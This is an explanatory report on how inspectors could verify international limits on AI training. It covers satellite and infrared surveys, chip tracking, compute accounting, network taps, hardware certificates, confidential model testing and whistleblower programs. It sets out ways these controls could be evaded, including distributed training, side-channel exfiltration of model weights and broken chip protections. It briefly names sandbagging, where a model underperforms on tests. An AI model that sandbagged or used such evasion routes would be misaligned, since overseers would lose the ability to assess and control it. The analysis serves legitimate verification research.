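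Inspectors would have many sites to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate, with 70 percent confidence, of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and notes that this probably misses company-owned and Chinese sites. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. The smaller data centers look much like other businesses that run day and night. The paper lists large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, and finds no outward feature of their power use that would distinguish a data center from them.

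Getting electricity data requires help from the electricity company, which a government hiding a site may control. The government may also generate its own power off the public grid. Electricity data are therefore most useful alongside images. A building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much power as a steelworks deserves a visit, though neither fact would be suspicious alone.

### What satellite images showed at two sites

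The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, tested ordinary satellite photographs on two large data centers whose locations were already public. At the first, in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, it compared the photographs with the builder's announcements.

The builder, Khazna, planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. On October 15, 2024, it announced that it had broken ground, and an image from the previous day supported this. On April 21, 2025, it announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 showed that workers had not even finished the foundations, and the steel did not appear to be nearing completion until August. The report acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures." But Khazna also changed its schedule. It first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, then said in April that an initial phase would be finished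 in December 2026.

Colossus was checked mainly against permits and figures from the local electricity company. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. By July it had received a permit for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

The photographs also gave a rough idea of the site's capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, counts a data center's cooling units and estimates how much heat they can remove. For Colossus, the estimate was about 200 to 500 MW, which included the published figure of 300 MW. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that range corresponds to 143,000 to 357,000 chips. An inspector could tell that the site was big enough for the 100-day run, but not whether it held twice as many chips as its owner declared.

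Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which presents a public map of frontier data centers, says that images, permits and hardware specifications together give a site's capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". It also considers the massive chillers of a large data center hard to hide. But a secret program would not file honest permits, so analysts would probably have to settle for a less precise estimate.

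Both tests checked claims about known places. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary photographs poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even a very large hall may look too generic. Photographs show only the outside of a finished building, so inspectors can't use them to count the chips inside, although images taken during construction may show how many rows of equipment the owner planned. Smaller sites often occupy existing buildings and may have no distinctive features. Epoch AI acknowledged to 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. It added that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it, since AI companies sometimes rent computing power under secret deals.

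Infrared images can show whether a site is working. Wasil and colleagues find them especially promising for concealed data centers because so much heat is hard to mask. In March 2026 the satellite company SatVu launched a second infrared satellite, which can distinguish details about 3.5 meters across. An earlier SatVu image with the same resolution, described in the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, shows a Bitcoin mine that uses 700 MW, more than three times as much as the worked run. In a country with several such mines, an infrared search would produce a list of places to visit, and inspectors would still have to find out what each was doing.

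### Tracking chips from the factory

Because buildings are ambiguous, several researchers would track the chips instead. Scher and Thiergart argue that a determined government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which needs only about 6 MW, but would have trouble getting the chips unnoticed. They also point out that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. A rule requiring every data center above 5 MW to admit inspectors would cover hundreds or thousands of buildings, including some that run classified government networks, and most would contain no AI chips.

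Scher and Thiergart also argue that few companies can make the chips, and they count fewer than 20 factories that inspectors would have to monitor. Those factories depend on even fewer suppliers, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also treat chip tracking as one of the main ways to rule out hidden clusters, supplemented by satellite images, information from suppliers and searches of suspected sites.

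Under their plan, inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. This is a material balance for chips:

missing chips = chips made − chips located − chips destroyed

Chips suit this method as Iraq's missiles did, because inspectors can count them one by one and check their serial numbers.

Random checks could expose a large diversion surprisingly quickly. Suppose a country has registered 2 million chips and secretly moved 145,000 of them, or 7.25 percent, to a hidden site. If inspectors pick 50 registered chips and ask to see them, the chance that at least one is missing is:

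1 − (1 − 0.0725)^50 ≈ 98 percent

If the country has moved only 5,000 chips, the same check has a 12 percent chance of finding a gap, and inspectors would have to ask for about 1,200 chips for a 95 percent chance. They would also need a way to recognize substitutes and to confirm that chips reported as scrapped were scrapped.

Inspectors could visit the sampled chips or check them remotely. For a remote check, a chip would answer timed messages from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away:

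300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The check depends on protecting the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. If someone copies the key, another device can reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that this method needs better security than existing chips have, but that inspectors could start counting chips by hand immediately if governments let them in.

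As with the accounts in Iraq, the weak point of the balance is the opening stock. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about half a million H100s in 2023 and between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024, before any international body was counting. The 145,000 chips in the example run would be 7 to 10 percent of the 2024 shipments alone. Investigators could try to trace old chips through sales records, but every resale makes this harder.

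Smuggling creates a similar gap after tracking begins, because the last accurate record of a smuggled chip may be a sale to a company that no longer has it. Customs officers could look for a surge of imports into a region whose declared sites do not need them. The US State Department already checks some exports of military technology before it grants a license and again after delivery, and Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting this program to AI chips. Such checks catch fake buyers more easily than real buyers who later resell the goods.

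Chips that never cross a border do not appear in customs data. This matters most for China, which is building its own supply chain. Scher counts the Chinese manufacturer SMIC among the few companies that make the most advanced chips. American export records would not cover its output, so inspectors would need access to the factories, where they could compare the chips produced with the materials going in. They would have to account for faulty chips too, since a factory could overstate its failures and set working chips aside. If China refused access, other governments would have to estimate its production from intelligence, and the uncertainty in that estimate could easily exceed 145,000 chips.

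### Training spread over many sites

A program can spread its chips across several sites. Google has trained versions of its Gemini model across multiple data centers, and researchers are working on methods that need less communication between sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could, for example, divide 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers, even if this cost, say, 30 percent more than using a single site.

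If the training run in the worked example were split into groups of 5,000 chips, it would need 29 sites of about 7 MW each. All of them would fall below the 10 MW threshold used in the worldwide count of data centers, and none would look like Colossus from above.

This also weakens chip tracking. Baker and colleagues suggest that users of small quantities could be exempt, which would spare universities and small companies trouble. But if 29 small groups of chips can do the work of one large one, the exemption has to be very small, and inspectors have to track many more owners. Gaming chips would be even harder to track if developers learned to combine them for large training runs, though Scher and Thiergart think insiders or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone collecting that many.

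Dividing a program also gives outsiders more chances to find part of it. If each of the 29 sites had an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, the chance that at least one came to light would be:

1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 95 percent

With a 2 percent chance per site, the figure drops to 44 percent. The sites would not really be independent, because a disguise that fooled analysts at one would probably fool them at the rest. An inspector who found one site would see 5,000 chips in an unremarkable building and would still have to show that they belonged to a larger program.

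### How many chips would escape?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. One of its researchers guesses that even if governments agreed to a halt, and inspectors tracked new chips from the factory and searched for old ones, they would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. He adds that nobody knows the true number.

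The range is wide enough to include both a failed program and a successful one.

| Untracked H100-equivalents | Time to complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 4 years |
| 145,000 | 100 days |
| 500,000 | 29 days |

These times assume that one program controls all the missing chips and can make them work together. If the chips were scattered among dozens of smugglers and forgotten storerooms, perhaps no owner would have enough. The researcher also expects the number of missing chips to fall as chips wear out and searches continue, although he knows of no good estimate of how long chips last.

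Better training methods would have the opposite effect. If the computation needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a program with 10,000 chips could achieve in about 160 days what would originally have taken it four years. An agreement that limited chips but not research might lose its effect even if inspectors never lost track of another chip.

### Research that fits in one room

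Limits on chips might slow this research if it needed a lot of computation. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 advances used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He then added up the computation behind the experiments in each advance's original paper.

A researcher with only eight H100 chips could have made about half of the 36 advances. A limit set at the total computation used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would also have allowed about half. Nine of the advances needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some required many chips for a short test. The most famous advance is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its inventors used eight older chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s running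 at 40 percent of full speed would complete in three and a half hours.

Scher calls a cluster of this size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world. Eight chips fit in a single server, and many universities and companies have innocent reasons to own one.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much computing power the research used. Researchers seldom report failed experiments in published papers, and he could not include the unpublished work of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On the other hand, researchers with little computing power would presumably use it more carefully. For the advances that used a significant amount, total computation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Barnett calculates that if the trends continued, a typical advance in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP.

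The main counterargument is that a small experiment cannot show whether an idea will work in a large model. Scher reports that experienced developers see many ideas succeed in small tests and then fail in larger models. A secret program that has to repeat its tests with thousands of chips is easier to find.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) support this with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without specific improvements and measured how much computation each improvement saved. Together, the improvements they tested reduced computation by less than a factor of 10. Including others from the literature, the total reduction at small scale was still less than a factor of 100.

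Most of the remaining gain came from changes that help more as models grow. The Transformer needed about one-eighth as much computation as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and one-twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. By extending the trend to the largest models of 2023, the team could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times. The move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88 percent of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The models they trained had at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so these figures depend on a very long extrapolation.

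If they are right, a program confined to small runs would improve much more slowly than if the computation needed fell to a third every year. The estimate that a 200 MW run could shrink to 9 MW in two years would then overstate the difficulty for inspectors.

But the Transformer also shows why the need for large-scale testing does not fully solve the problem. Its benefits were greatest in large models, yet its inventors found it with eight chips. A secret group could develop a promising method in one room, then wait to test it at scale until the group had more computing power or a limit on chips had expired.

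*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise a model's capability only up to a ceiling set by its training computation. In that case, a secret program with few chips would soon reach the ceiling. But the paper also suggests that past advances may have favored large models because companies kept building larger ones. Under a lasting limit on computation, researchers might instead learn to get more from small runs, as some university laboratories already try to do. Nobody has observed research under such a limit, so the evidence from 2012 to 2023 may be a poor guide to it.

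It is also unclear how large a convincing test has to be. Barnett projects that a typical advance in 2028 would take 1,000 chips, which would draw about 1.4 MW. Inspectors looking from outside would have to distinguish the site from hospitals and cold stores that use similar amounts of power.

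## What could inspectors check inside an AI data center?

At a declared AI data center, inspectors could count the chips, which satellites cannot see. Suppose the owner has declared 100,000 H100s, in 12,500 servers of eight chips each. Inspectors could count the servers, read serial numbers and compare the building with its drawings. Baker and colleagues also suggest visits during construction, as the IAEA makes to nuclear plants, so that inspectors can check for hidden rooms. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras could record chips arriving or leaving.

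Inspectors could roughly check the chip count against the building's power supply. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts. If the building had equipment for 200 megawatts, inspectors would ask what the rest was for, though the owner might only be planning to expand.

Inspectors could also check the wiring between racks. When many racks train one model, they constantly exchange large updates to it, while inference (running a trained model to answer requests) mostly moves text. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the fast links between racks at about 400 gigabytes per second and suggests replacing them with ordinary cables that carry about 100 megabytes per second, or 1/4,000 as much. An inspector could confirm the change by looking, but it would limit only what the site could do afterward, and some kinds of training need much less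 communication.

Some servers would have to be opened. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes a range of inspections, from a quick look to X-rays and complete dismantling. If 2 percent of the servers contained an undeclared part that inspectors would recognize, opening 150 at random would give them this chance of finding one:

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95 percent

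After all of this, inspectors could be sure what hardware is present but still not know how it is used, because racks look the same whether they are training a permitted model or a prohibited one. Control-room screens don't settle the question, since the owner programs what they show. In a biological plant, inspectors can swab a fermenter for traces of earlier work, but a chip may retain no such traces once new data overwrites its memory.

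### Declared and undeclared computation

Baker and colleagues start from the owner's confidential declaration of the models, data and code that its chips have processed. Inspectors then have to determine whether the declared computations are as described and within the rules, and whether the owner has left any out.

Inspectors would need to check whether a declaration is true and whether the computation it describes is allowed. They would also need to look for undeclared computation, which could take place at a declared data center or at a hidden one that they would have to find by other means.

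An owner who wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these four checks. If three of them would each catch a violation 95 percent of the time and the fourth only 20 percent, a rational owner would cheat where only the fourth applies, and the whole system would catch the violation about 20 percent of the time.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors could test a declared training run by repeating parts of it. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, called checkpoints. The owner would load the code, the training data and two neighboring checkpoints onto a computer that inspectors trust. The inspectors would then train the model from the earlier checkpoint and check whether the result matches the later one.

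They would not have to repeat much. Suppose the owner has saved enough checkpoints to divide a run into 100,000 segments, and 1 percent of the segments are false. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

Inspectors would repeat only 0.3 percent of the work. If the original run used 100,000 chips for 100 days, 300 similar chips could do the check in the same time.

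Random samples often miss fraud confined to a few segments. If somebody joined the records of two different runs, perhaps only one of the 100,000 segments would be false, and the same check would have a 0.3 percent chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore also want to run tests that take little computation on every segment, such as checking whether the numbers inside the model jump abruptly.

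The owner might also invent a record of training that never happened but that still passes when inspectors re-run it. To make this harder, the two sides could order the training data by a random process that neither controls. Inspectors could also test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data supposedly used just before it was saved, as real checkpoints tend to. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have tried these defenses only in limited experiments. A random order also does not suit runs in which the model generates new data during training.

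An honest owner's results may not exactly match the inspectors', because AI chips round their arithmetic and small differences can build up. *DiFR* (2025) presents a way to handle this for inference. The owner declares the model, its numerical precision, its settings and the starting number for its random choices. The inspectors run the same request on a trusted copy, score each token (a word or part of a word) in the owner's output, and judge whether the differences look like ordinary rounding or a different model.

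Any allowance for rounding leaves some room for false outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the allowance may be unnecessary, because rounding differences are not random. An inspector can reproduce an output exactly if they know the hardware, the software, the model, how the chips divided the work, and the batch size (the number of requests handled together). Most of these stay fixed, but the batch size changes with demand, so the owner would have to record it.

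With this method, the inspectors must trust the computer that repeats the work, and the owner must trust it not to leak the model, the training data or customers' requests. The tools are more developed for inference than for training. A match doesn't show that the chips did nothing else in either case.

### Recording traffic

Inspectors could use network taps, devices that copy or summarize the data passing through a cable, to compare the traffic with what the declared work should have produced. Ideally, a large undeclared job would stand out.

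The most revealing place for a tap is between individual chips. According to Baker and colleagues, those links carry about a terabyte per second, and manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced and closely guarded hardware to fit taps there. Links between servers are easier to reach and carry about 100 gigabytes per second. Even at that rate, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in:

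1,000 gigabytes ÷ 100 gigabytes per second = 10 seconds

Taps would therefore have to keep random samples or short summaries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes summarizing the traffic with a device that would sit between the data center and the outside world and compute a hash of everything that passed. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and even a slight change to the data produces a different hash.

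The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the owner stored the data. Later, the inspectors would choose some of the hashes and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure computer for checking. The owner could not then substitute a more innocent record, because its hash would not match the one the inspectors already held.

Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter on the outgoing cable would let the owner confirm that only correct hashes were leaving. Where the device needed random numbers, each side would commit to one before seeing the other's. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. As of April 2026, they had published a specification but not a working device.

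A tap at the boundary would not stop secret computation inside the building. It is meant to stop the owner from getting the results out, which works only if no data can go around it. MIRI's study of this problem considers radio signals, sound, power cables and other routes. It proposes metal enclosures, jamming, sensors and unannounced inspections at a guarded site. These would not have to block every leak. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters of eight bits each would take this long to escape:

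(70 billion × 8) ÷ 5,000 ≈ 112 million seconds, or 3.5 years

The study estimates that the materials would cost less than 1 percent of the price of the monitored chips and their equipment, but the estimate comes from three weeks of desk research rather than a test. A slow leak is more useful for some secrets than others. At the same speed, a one-megabyte description of a new training method would leak out in less than half an hour.

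MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines several of these ideas. Taps would collect the evidence, the owner would commit to its records in advance, and inspectors would check random samples on computers with no outside connection. The hardest part may be interpreting traffic from inside the data center. According to Baker and colleagues, no one has yet solved the problem of showing from such traffic that a group of chips ran only the declared program. If the chips encrypt their messages, inspectors would also need a safe way to use the keys.

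### Measuring power

Electricity meters would reveal much less about the owner's secrets. A meter on each server can show when its chips are working, and the pattern of power use over time may show whether they are training a model or serving customers. Such meters already exist, but a large site would need many, and inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

Estimating FLOP from electricity use is much harder. The energy needed for each operation depends on the kind of arithmetic, the amount of data the chips move and the temperature. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 model, whose training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

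Inspectors need an estimate of the total for compute accounting. For 100,000 H100s working for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of their full speed, it is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

If inspectors can account for 95 percent of this, the remainder is:

3.5 × 10^26 × 0.05 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 5 percent error in accounting for this site's computation could therefore hide a model above that threshold. To rule out such a model, inspectors would have to bring the error below about 2.9 percent here, and lower still at a larger site.

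| Share unexplained | 100,000 chips for 100 days | 1 million chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 percent | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 0.1 percent | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with the material balance of a large reprocessing plant.

The 40 percent figure is the least certain number in the calculation. Baker and colleagues report that chips may run at below 1 percent to around 90 percent of full speed, depending on the task and the skill of the programmers. If the owner in the example actually achieved 45 percent, the chips did about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP more than inspectors thought. If inspectors assumed 50 percent to be safe, an honest owner who achieved 40 percent would seem to be hiding 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest giving honest owners technical help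 to reach the assumed speed, and perhaps compensation.

Chips also repeat some calculations during training, because this can be more efficient than storing the results. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an owner declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 including the repeats. If inspectors always allowed for that much repetition, an owner whose program repeated nothing could hide a third of the chips' work. An agreement could limit repetition, but that would make training less efficient. Inference normally involves no repetition, so it is simpler to account for.

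An owner could also inflate the declared total with work that the chips never did. Inspectors would catch some of this by re-running samples, and they might also notice claims that are implausible. Baker and colleagues write that it would be suspicious if an AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

Scher and Thiergart rate compute accounting as moderately feasible within a year. That seems more plausible for a site that runs a few declared models all day than for one that rents its chips to thousands of customers, where inspectors would have to identify and model each customer's programs.

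### Security features built into chips

Outside measurements would matter less if the chips themselves could keep a reliable record. Some of the necessary technology exists. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and can confirm to an outsider which program is running. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, devices in a data center can already prove to third parties that they are, for example, genuine Nvidia chips with the latest security updates.

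Baker and colleagues would extend this to a signed certificate for each computation, stating what code and data produced a model or an answer. Each chip could keep a count of its certificates in protected storage. Inspectors would compare that count with the number of certificates the owner handed over, to check that the owner had not thrown any away.

Certificates could be more precise than inferences from power or traffic, and the owner could keep the model and data encrypted. But inspectors would have to trust the chips, which may come from designers and factories in the country under inspection. The chips' protections could also be broken. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken those of leading companies, and they cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such protections from Intel and AMD.

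Some flaws in the hardware cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost:

4 million × $30,000 = $120 billion

*Beyond Training* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower use, proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. It rates this as "near-term" and estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it. But among the main AI services, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock did not offer it to customers who send requests to a model, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any such feature. A regulator checking companies in its own country may be willing to trust Nvidia's hardware, but rival governments would need much stronger evidence that nobody had tampered with the chips.

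### Testing a model without taking it away

Even a perfect record of how a company trained a model may not show whether the model breaks a rule. If an agreement prohibits models with certain dangerous abilities, inspectors have to test models for those abilities. A developer will not want to give a foreign inspector a copy of a model that cost billions of dollars, and the inspector may not want to reveal the test questions to the developer.

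A jointly trusted computer could protect both secrets. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply, secure and operate the chips. The owner controls the space around the chips, supervises the operators and blocks every outside connection. The owner loads the model and the inspectors load their tests. After the tests, only an agreed result may leave, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

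In this form of managed access, the owner hides the whole model and shows inspectors only its results on the test.

The owner can limit how much information gets out by capping the number of answers inspectors receive. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, about two billionths of the size of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. A single answer could still reveal something valuable, such as whether the developer uses a certain method. The two sides could therefore agree on a program that lets inspectors question the model but not read the numbers inside it.

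Inspectors would have to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could prepare the model to pass. They would also have to make sure that the model was not a decoy. One way is to run a random sample of customers' prompts through the tested copy and compare its answers with the ones customers received. If the answers match, the company was probably serving the model that the inspectors tested.

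Strict secrecy makes it hard to follow up a strange result. A human inspector might want to look at the model's answers and write new questions, but each round would release more information. Baker and colleagues consider using AI inspectors, whose memory could be erased afterward, but doubt that such systems are reliable enough yet. The tests are also imperfect. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists among the open challenges "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it could.

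According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has already piloted a simpler version, running confidential safety tests with the developer Anthropic and the organization OpenMined using security features in existing hardware. The pilot shows that a company and a government can organize such a test when both want it to succeed. It is much weaker evidence that the method would work against a state trying to cheat, because Baker and colleagues expect that hackers could defeat the current features.

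### How soon could any of this work?

In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computation cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort, and possibly after only "a few years". Their plan needs two things that do not exist at scale: simple, purpose-built verification hardware in data centers, and a neutral data center that both sides have checked and can use for confidential tests.

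The estimate assumes that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss, that better methods would quickly reduce the number of chips needed, and that inspectors would have to check secret military and intelligence uses. A plan that works under these difficult conditions should also work under easier ones. But the estimate depends on governments making the effort, and they would have to pay for the hardware before knowing whether a rival would sign an agreement.

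*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines what governments could install in about a year. It concludes that existing prototypes would probably not slow training much, because some modern training methods can work with little communication between machines. According to the paper, confidence in a substantial effect would require at least one of three measures.

| Measure | Reason for the threshold | Author's assessment |
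|---|---|---|
| Account for more than 95 percent of computation or memory | An owner might have about 5 percent of its chips at secret sites anyway | Probably practical, but not robustly demonstrated |
| Erase the servers' memory every few minutes | An undeclared model would not have time to load | Perhaps impractical |
| Leave less than 0.01 percent of output open to hidden messages | Too little data could escape to support training | About 1 percent in current prototypes |

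The last row contains the clearest measured result for an existing prototype, a gap of 1 percent, which is 100 times the target of 0.01 percent. If a rack may send 100 kilobytes per second, the prototype's gap lets through one kilobyte per second, while the target would allow only 10 bytes per second. The finding that inference is exactly repeatable suggests that the gap could shrink, as long as inspectors know all the conditions they need to reproduce.

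To erase memory, inspectors would make the chips fill it with random data and would then request pieces of that data. A chip that had kept something else in the space could not return them quickly enough. The check has to cover nearly all of the memory, because a one-gigabyte model would fit in 0.005 percent of the 19,200 gigabytes in a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each. Frequent erasure would be effective because the cables are slow. At 100 kilobytes per second, a three-gigabyte model would take more than eight hours to load, and the owner would have to start again after each erasure.

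Whether the 95 percent threshold is strict enough depends on the purpose of the rules. At the 100,000-chip site, it would leave up to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained. That may be acceptable if governments only want to slow the largest projects, which use far more, but the threshold would be too loose to enforce a ban on every training run above 10^25 FLOP.

The author later became more optimistic, adding a note to the essay that the measures seem feasible on short notice and that someone would probably build prototypes of some of them within a few months. On both the sceptical and the hopeful view, inspectors could not rely on these methods yet. The two views differ mainly on how much time and preparation governments would have.

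By the middle of 2026, engineers had begun to build some of the verification tools. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The company is also working on power analysis, hashing and memory erasure. The post gives no results, and Amodo has an interest in making the field sound promising.

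According to the description of *Fides*, an open-source program for testing network taps, Amodo graded 17 pieces of engineering that its approach needs and found only four active, with six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These counts add up to 18, so at least one of the figures must be wrong, but most of the work clearly remained to be done.

According to Amodo, the start-up Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. The attackers have technical authority over the test plan and publish their results, including the failures. This should produce better evidence than a demonstration by the builders, who can miss the same weakness in testing that they missed in the design. But a test on a few racks may not reveal every problem that would appear across 12,500 servers, where inspectors would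 have to install thousands of devices and investigate every false alarm.

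## What could staff and internal records show about secret AI work?

Meters and network taps can show that a data center's chips are busy, but the people who planned the work know what it is for and write much of this down. Engineers try many settings before a large training run, and without a record of the ones that failed, they will waste time trying them again. Scher expects even prohibited research to leave a paper trail for this reason.

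### The records a training run leaves

| Record | What it could show about an undisclosed run | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Code history: each change to the software, with its author and date | Who built the training program, and when | Often nobody |
| Experiment logs | The settings, progress and results of each attempt | Often nobody |
| Job schedules | Which chips were busy, for how long and for which team | The cloud company, if the developer rents its chips |
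| Model files | A model that no declared run could have produced | The cloud company, perhaps in encrypted form |
| Messages between staff | What the work was for, and who knew about it | The company that runs the messaging service |
| Purchase orders | Chips, data and contractors that no declared project needed | Suppliers and banks |

A developer that owns its data center may have the only copies of the code history, experiment logs, job schedules and model files. It can delete them, or keep a secret project on separate machines from the beginning. Suppliers' copies of purchase orders are much harder to alter, but like Iraq's foreign invoices, they do not show what the buyer did with the goods.

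Job schedules could still help, because inspectors can check them against the number of chips. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s. In 100 days they provide:

100,000 × 24 hours × 100 = 240 million chip-hours

If the schedules account for only 200 million chip-hours, inspectors would ask about the other 40 million. At 40 percent of full speed, the chips could perform about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP in those hours. They may have been idle or broken, or somebody may have removed a job from the list. A careful violator would leave the job in the schedule under a false name, and inspectors would then need the code or the model file to discover what it was.

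The most important evidence, the model itself, is also easy to carry. A model with 70 billion eight-bit parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, so an employee could take it out of the building on a pocket-sized drive, and an employer can hide a copy just as easily.

Scher suggests requiring AI developers to keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and to give inspectors the ones they request. Inspectors could compare these records with the products the company releases. He also describes a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code, which would make the code's history hard to rewrite but would not include code the company never entered. Scher thinks record-keeping would be easier for companies to accept than a permanent auditor but would give weaker evidence.

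International search warrants would give inspectors access to files that a company had not offered. Scher suggests that a judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve the warrants. Even with a warrant, inspectors would need to know which building and computers to search, and an employee may be the only person who can tell them.

### How many people would know?

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named in their papers on three well-known models.

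| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies used different definitions, and the lists probably leave out many people who could notice a violation, such as data center technicians and suppliers' staff. Secretly altering chips or monitoring equipment would involve even more people. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing said that many of a chip maker's employees would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

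But these were commercial projects whose owners had no reason to keep the staff small. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could use a small, carefully vetted staff and keep them under surveillance. A government could also tell most of the workers that they were training a permitted model, as Soviet managers told scientists that their work was defensive.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Baker and colleagues propose formal whistleblower programs that the governments concerned would agree on in advance. Employees would confidentially see some of the claims their employer had made to inspectors. Otherwise, an engineer might know that a training run took place but not that the company left it out of its declaration. Inspectors would also meet employees regularly in person, so that an employer could not quietly block their messages. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would ask only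 about compliance.

Rewards could encourage people to come forward. Scher would base them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, though any relatives who stayed behind could still be in danger.

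The main advantage of these programs is speed. They need no new hardware, so governments could start them while engineers were still testing network taps. But Baker and colleagues call the programs' effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

Staff might be more loyal under an agreement that made the research illegal. Scher guesses that total effort on the most advanced AI would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The people who continued would have accepted the risk of prison, and some would believe strongly in the work, so they would probably be less willing to report it than today's employees.

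Interviews could catch even people who do not intend to reveal anything, because inspectors could question employees separately and compare the details, as in Iraq. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee an interview to guard against misconduct, but if that government ordered the secret project, the researcher would be speaking in front of it.

Better lie detection would make interviews more useful. Scher would sponsor research on it and use even unreliable results as a reason to investigate further. Because governments could abuse the technology, Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing it. American intelligence agencies already use polygraphs, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that they work for screening.

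### Signed statements and resident auditors

Scher also proposes that at least five employees from different divisions each regularly declare in writing that their organization is not doing or planning prohibited research. Similarly, an American law requires chief executives and finance officers to certify their company's accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements.

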